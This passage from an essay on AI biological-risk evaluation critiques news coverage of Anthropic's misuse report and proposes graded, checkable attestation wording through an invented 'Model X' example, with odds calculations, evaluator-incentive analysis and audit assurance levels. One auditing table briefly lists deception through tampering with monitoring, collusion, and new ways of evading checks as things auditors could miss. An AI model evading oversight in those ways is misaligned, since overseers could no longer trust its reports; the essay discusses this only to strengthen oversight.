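On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models, including cases of cyberattacks, surveillance and propaganda. The report also described scientists who had used Claude for biological research that might help in developing weapons. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) repeats the most important qualification from The New York Times, that Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose.

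The research might therefore not have led to a weapon, and the people doing it might not have wanted one. Slashdot's "possible" allows for both doubts. The Associated Press report, Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, kept the first doubt, but its opening sentence attributed the requests to "bad actors", which treats their intent as settled. Ortutay also reported that in one of the cases, the user had wanted Claude's help with a grant application, which may deserve blocking but is very different from building a weapon.

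Other headlines dropped both doubts:

- Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, had a summary that referred only to "potentially dangerous biological research".
- Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude to Develop Biological Weapons*, likewise kept the word "possibly" in the summary but not in the headline.
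- Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, had a headline in which "caught" implies guilt.
- Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) presented both the intent and the weapons as facts.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* made the strongest claim. Its opening sentence described the report as covering cases in which researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". In the other stories, Anthropic had blocked or shut something down, but this sentence suggests that the researchers had gone ahead with the work.

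Some headlines about the CIA's judgment on COVID-19 also left out its hedges. Anthropic made this mistake more likely by referring, in a statement about the whole report, to its responsibility to disclose "malicious misuse". That phrase fits a cyberattack but not research whose purpose Anthropic could not establish.

### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but he worries that someone will one day find a way around the models' present weaknesses, and that a model that seemed a useful but unreliable assistant will turn out to be much more. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

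The November results partly support this. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what number would have triggered the threshold. If nobody sets one beforehand, the company can always decide that the latest increase was not quite enough. The teams also reported problems with products and tools that were not necessarily caused by the model. Better tools might fix these problems without a new model, and so without a new system card.

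Comparing each model with the last can also miss a dangerous gradual rise in capability. Anthropic justified its judgment on Opus 5.5 partly by how little the model differed from Mythos 5.1, which it had described as a modest advance on Mythos 5. Five successive gains of 20 percent would make a model about two and a half times as capable. The Senate committee criticized a similar layering of judgments in the Iraq estimate. Anthropic's position is stronger because it tests each model afresh, but several of its tests have lost much of their value. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the numerical marks on most of the automated tests for known weapons, and Anthropic plans to retire another test because it doubts that the scores reflect real-world success.

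Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards although it judged that neither had reached CB-2, so that the public versions would still be protected if that judgment was wrong. For the Mythos versions, which have looser safeguards, it relies more on choosing the right users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that biomedical researchers must apply for access through a program the company had recently expanded.

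Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives a further reason for caution: a sophisticated attacker can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. This is plausible, and it fits the September cases, in which Anthropic could not tell what the scientists intended. But Anthropic cites the 2026 annual threat assessment as making clear that "such actors exist", meaning sophisticated actors who want to use its models to do harm. The assessment supports only part of this, and it never connects AI with biological weapons. Anthropic kept the assessment's "could" and correctly rendered "probably" as "likely", but the judgment that countries probably have weapons programs does not show that they want to use Claude.

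Precautions also protect people only where they are applied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed, in the August risk report, a gap in its biological safeguards that had lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Most of the coverage led with a different risk rating. During those eleven months, outsiders who relied on the statement that Anthropic had applied its safeguards could not have known about the gap.

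## Writing an AI-bio attestation in graded terms

AI developers seldom say how likely their biological-risk findings are to be true, although a likelihood alone would give an attacker little help. An invented case shows how an attester could do better. A developer has tested whether its new model, Model X, gives novices substantial uplift, and is keeping the results secret. An outside evaluator has read them and wants to tell the public what it concluded. It might write:

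> Having reviewed confidential results, we cannot rule out that Model X provides meaningful uplift to malicious actors.

Nobody could ever show this sentence to be wrong. "Meaningful" could be any size, "malicious actors" could be students or a state laboratory, and "cannot rule out" gives no likelihood. The evaluator could write this instead:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Suppose 200 people with a science degree but no laboratory training spend eight weeks on a set of harmless stand-in tasks. Half have the internet, and half also have Model X with its safeguards off. Those with the model will finish the set at least twice as often. |
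| Likelihood | This is likely (about 70%). Before we saw the results, we put the chance at 40%. |
| Confidence | We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because it depends mainly on one small trial and another trial could change it a lot. |
| Sources | We read the results of the developer's trial with 40 people and the scores from three written tests, one of which we repeated. We asked for the participants' transcripts, but the developer declined. |
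| Dissent | Our five reviewers' estimates were 35, 65, 70, 75 and 80%. The reviewer at 35% doubts that success on the trial's written tasks would carry over to a laboratory. |
| What would change our judgment | We would go below 50% if people with the model did no better in a second trial, and above 85% if they finished twice as often in it. |
| Withheld | We are withholding the tasks, answers and detailed scores, because they would show an attacker where the model helps most. A government institute has read them and confirms that this summary is fair. |
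| Interests | The developer paid us a fixed fee in advance. It could correct facts but not our conclusions. None of us owns its shares. |
| Version | This applies to the version we tested in October 2026. It lapses if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. |

### A claim that someone could check

Developers sometimes defend a model with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend defining a safety case's main claim in numbers. "Unacceptable risk", for example, could mean a probability above a stated level of losing more than a stated number of lives or sum of money. The evaluator of Model X likewise defines "substantial uplift" as finishing at least twice as often.

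The size of the imagined trial matters too. If a fifth of people finish without the model and two fifths finish with it, a trial of 200 people would find a statistically significant difference nearly nine times in ten. A much smaller trial could easily miss the difference, and both sides would then claim to have been right.

It also matters when the evaluator chose the mark. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

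A checkable claim covers less than most people want to know. Harmless tasks are a stand-in for dangerous ones, and completing them is not evidence about whether anyone intends an attack. The evaluator can't close this gap with better wording, but readers of the full statement can at least see it.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Readers need to know what the evaluator withheld from the public and what the developer withheld from the evaluator. Danger justifies keeping the tasks and answers from the public, but it is a weaker reason to keep transcripts from an evaluator who has already agreed to protect secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

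For material that is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement in the developer's report. Developers can also publish a test question with the dangerous parts blacked out and say how hard it is compared with the other questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a similar arrangement: the company publishes a summary of the audit, and the auditor attests that the summary is fair.

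In its review of Anthropic's argument about automated AI research, METR listed the nonpublic material it had seen, including a draft of an internal review. The Model X statement includes a similar list, so readers can see that the main evidence is a trial the developer ran itself.

### How far "likely" should move a reader

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the claim about Model X is true. The reader also thinks that this evaluator says "likely" in 70 percent of the cases where such a claim is true and in 20 percent of the cases where it is false. Among 1,000 similar claims, 100 would be true, and the evaluator would call 70 of those "likely". The other 900 would be false, and it would call 180 of those "likely". The chance that a claim it calls "likely" is true is therefore:

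70 / (70 + 180) = 28%

The reader ends up at 28 percent, even though the evaluator said 70, because the two started from different estimates. The secret results moved the evaluator from 40 percent, or odds of 2 to 3, to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3, which multiplied its odds by 3.5. The reader's assumptions also multiply the odds by 3.5 (70 divided by 20), but the reader started at 10 percent, or odds of only 1 to 9.

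This is why the evaluator should publish its starting estimate. Without it, readers can't separate what the secret evidence added from what the evaluator already believed. A reader who thinks the evaluator had good grounds for starting at 40 percent should end up closer to 70 than to 28.

Now suppose a second evaluator also says "likely". What the reader should think depends on what the second evaluator looked at:

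| What the second evaluator did | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|
| Read the same results and reasoned in the same way | 28% |
| Read the same results but might have caught an error | about 30% |
| Ran a separate trial and was equally reliable | about 58% |

The middle row assumes that, once the first evaluator has said "likely", the second agrees in 90 percent of cases where the claim is true and 80 percent where it is false. Because these rates are so close, the second evaluator's agreement adds little evidence. Barrett and colleagues make the related point that a second piece of evidence in a safety case can raise confidence if it works in a sufficiently different way from the first. A press release that cites "three independent reviews" of one trial should therefore move readers much less than three trials would.

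### Risks below 1 percent

Even if Model X doubles novices' success rate, the chance of a catastrophe may still be very small. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year without the model, and the same number of people try, doubling the success rate raises it to about 0.2 percent.

ODNI's scale goes no lower than 1 percent. If an attester describes an annual risk of 0.2 percent as "almost no chance" (1–5%), a reader who takes the middle of the band will think the risk is 3 percent, which is fifteen times too high. For an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss would seem to be $3 billion a year instead of $200 million. Other readers will treat "almost no chance" as zero.

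The climate panel's "exceptionally unlikely" would reduce the overstatement, but it covers both one chance in 200 and one in a million. For risks this small, the attester should give a number instead, such as "about 1 in 500 a year".

"A year" is an essential part of that phrase. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can look improbable for one person's use of a system and probable for everyone's use of it over a year. If each of two million independent users has a one in ten million chance of causing a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is about 18 percent, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

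A harder problem is whether anyone can know that a risk is as low as 0.2 percent. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at 0.01 percent, and there is a 95 percent chance that the argument is sound. If it isn't, the risk is 4 percent. The overall risk is:

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.21%

Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A developer who publishes only the 0.01 percent understates the risk about twentyfold, even if every calculation inside the argument is correct. ODNI asks analysts to pay particular attention to alternative explanations when an improbable event would have a large impact, and an AI attester should do the same. It could write, "We are most likely to be wrong if the testers failed to get the model's best performance."

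### Keeping score when nothing happens

Nobody can learn whether an attester is well calibrated by waiting for biological attacks. If the yearly risk is 0.2 percent, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 96 percent. If it is 3 percent, the chance is still 54 percent. Twenty years without an attack would therefore do little to show which estimate was better, and by then the models in question would be long obsolete.

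Attesters could instead make forecasts on substitute questions, which have answers within months:

- Will people with Model X finish twice as often in a second trial?
- Will outside testers get past the model's safeguards within 30 days?
- Will the developer's next model score above a stated mark on the same written test?

McCaslin and colleagues already want developers to predict how future models will perform in the near term and to state what would prove their conclusions wrong. A further step, based on the intelligence agencies' experience, is to keep a running score of how often the developers turn out to be right.

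Checking an evaluator's calibration takes a fair number of forecasts. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives 70 percent to each of ten independent events, the share that happen could easily be as much as 28 points above or below 70 percent. With 50 events, the margin is about 13 points. One evaluator might need several years to make that many forecasts, so it would make sense to include questions about many models and publish one Brier score for all of them.

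Evaluators could also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose the questions. If the answers are too sensitive to publish, the institute that holds the withheld results could do the scoring and publish only the total.

A good score on these questions supports an evaluator's judgments about what a model can do, but it doesn't prove that the evaluator can forecast attacks. Attacks also depend on what people want to do, which a laboratory trial doesn't measure. An attester that estimates the chance of an attack should say that nobody has scored its attack forecasts.

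### When the label gets lost

Officials dropped "low confidence" from the CIA's judgment on COVID-19, but cited the same phrase to dismiss the report on bomb damage in Iran. An AI developer could likewise omit "moderate confidence" when announcing a judgment it likes and emphasize it when announcing one it doesn't.

Even when people repeat the label, its meaning is unclear. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that "high confidence" in the 2002 Iraq estimate could have meant a 90 percent chance, or a 60 percent chance on which most analysts agreed. O'Reilly writes in *Uncertainty* that the climate panel's stylized language is hard to read and that people sometimes use it cynically.

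The evaluator can make readers less dependent on the label "moderate" by giving the reason for it in the same sentence. Someone who reads "it depends mainly on one small trial" learns how limited the evidence is, even if the label is dropped. The evaluator could also write its own short version for reporters: "Model X likely (about 70%) doubles novices' success on harmless tasks, but the main evidence is one small trial." A reporter can still cut the second half, but doesn't have to assemble the sentence from a nine-row table.

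Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such material on its intended readers before relying on it, and prefer diagrams to text for executives. They also suggest stating the chance of harm, because people may accept a risk more readily when it is described as a "90 percent chance of no harm" than as a "10 percent chance of harm".

### Numbers that look too exact

The evaluator's 70 percent is only the median of five people's opinions, so it could create what Wintle and colleagues, quoting an earlier writer, call an "illusion of rigor". A simple remedy is to publish all five opinions. Another, from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), is to give a range, such as 25 to 50 percent, instead of a single figure.

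The lack of precision may matter less than it seems. A reader who started at 10 percent would have ended at 20 percent if the evaluator had said 60 percent, and at 40 percent if the evaluator had said 80 percent. Either way, the reader learns that the claim is much more plausible than it had seemed, but still less likely than not. The reader could not have made even that rough calculation from "cannot rule out."

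A range lets an attester choose whichever end is convenient. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes how a cautious assessor might use the upper bound of a harm's probability, while one who wanted fewer regulatory requirements might use the lower bound. An attester should publish both ends and a best estimate, so that readers can see which of the three figures a policy uses.

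False precision becomes a greater danger when someone multiplies many guesses together. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95 percent confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each of seven parts:

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

With 95 percent confidence in each part, the total would have been only about 70 percent. They doubt that anyone could justify figures as high as 99.3 percent for uncertain future events. Their method also assumes that the parts are independent and all necessary, so a more thorough argument with more parts tends to score worse. They still conclude that trying to estimate the numbers can improve a safety case, because it makes people look for the weakest part. That gives an evaluator good reason to do the calculation, but not to publish the result to three digits.

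### What the attester stands to gain

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to please it. On the earlier assumptions, a neutral evaluator of Model X would not say "likely" in 30 percent of true cases and 80 percent of false ones, so if it didn't use the word, the reader's estimate would fall from 10 percent to 4. Suppose instead that the evaluator wants to keep its client and avoids saying "likely" in 60 percent of true cases and 90 percent of false ones. If it didn't use the word, the estimate would fall only to about 7 percent. If it did, the estimate would rise to about 31 percent, slightly more than for a neutral evaluator, because this one had a reason not to say it.

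An organization that raises money by warning about AI can also be biased toward finding danger, which makes its reassurances more convincing than its warnings. Barrett and colleagues count experts as agreeing only when those who agree have different incentives, which is a sensible rule for readers too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the result, but says this isn't enough because an auditor may still hope for more work. It also recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Banning everyone from owning shares would be difficult, since many people who understand these models own shares in the companies that make them. In other industries, auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. An AI evaluator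 with only a handful of possible clients would struggle to stay below that.

Disclosure helps readers adjust for a bias but doesn't remove it. A better solution is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. Anthropic has a partial version of this for its risk reports. According to Mowshowitz, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold it to its public mission, can request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

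### What auditors' assurance means

Auditors have their own graded terms, and AI evaluators are starting to borrow them. The main international definitions are in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants who check information other than past financial accounts. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor checks enough to make the risk of wrongly approving the information acceptably low, then gives an opinion on it. For "limited assurance", the auditor checks less, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the information is materially wrong.

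Both terms describe how thoroughly someone has checked a statement, not the probability of an event. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer had correctly reported a 1 percent risk, or a 70 percent one. The evaluator of Model X, who never saw the transcripts, might add, "We give limited assurance that the developer reported its trial accurately." A reader would be wrong to take "limited" to mean that the uplift was small, because the word describes how thoroughly the evaluator checked the developer's report.

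The word "attestation" can also cause confusion. The IAASB uses "attestation engagement" only when someone other than the auditor did the measuring. The evaluator's review of the developer's trial would fit this definition, but the evaluator's own repeat of the written test would not.

*Frontier AI Auditing* extends the two grades to four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could still miss |
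|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring, or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The last column is the most useful because it shows which kinds of mistake or dishonesty remain possible. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* considered only the lowest level to be achievable immediately, and gave a very uncertain estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 per audit. Assurance depends on access as well as time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that an auditor without a certain minimum of access can give only limited assurance, and may be able to confirm what a company's policy is meant to do but not whether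 it works.

Limited assurance can mislead in the same way as "we found no evidence", which after a three-week review may mean only that the evaluator didn't have time to find any. The attestation should therefore give both the level of checking and a probability.

### Proposals to borrow the wording

AI safety researchers have discussed using the climate panel's likelihood terms in public statements about AI risk, with the number printed after each term. One advantage is that the panel has long used these terms on a controversial subject. But the terms don't distinguish between probabilities below 1 percent or between those above 99 percent, where some of the most important AI risks may lie. The panel also sometimes combines likelihood and confidence in one sentence, which ODNI forbids. Dethier (2023) quotes a sentence in which the panel calls a temperature range "likely" and adds "with high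 confidence".

Other proposals borrow the structure of intelligence estimates but not their vocabulary. Barrett and colleagues propose showing executives the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical confidence level side by side. They also describe a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator gives a judgment, the reasons for it and the evidence that could disprove it. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include notable disagreements, but their checklist doesn't require a likelihood term or a confidence level. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies that checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025, so outsiders can already use it to find what a report leaves out.

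The Model X statement combines published recommendations with some inferences from the intelligence record:

| Part | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claim defined in numbers | Barrett and colleagues |
| Likelihood term | ODNI, for intelligence analysts |
| Number beside the term | Experiments by Wintle and colleagues |
| Separate sentence on confidence, with a reason | ODNI, for intelligence analysts |
| Dissent, and what would change the judgment | ODNI, McCaslin and colleagues |
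| Independent party that has seen the withheld material | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Access the developer refused, and the evaluator's interests | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Estimate before seeing the results | Inference from the rule for updating odds |
| "1 in 500 a year" for very small risks | Inference from the gap in ODNI's scale |
| Running score on substitute questions | Inference from the problems of scoring intelligence forecasts |

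Applying ODNI's rules to AI is also an inference, since ODNI wrote them for intelligence analysts. The experiments on likelihood terms don't show whether people would read a statement this long. Researchers could find out by giving some people the vague sentence about Model X and others the full statement, then asking both groups how likely they think the model is to double novices' success.
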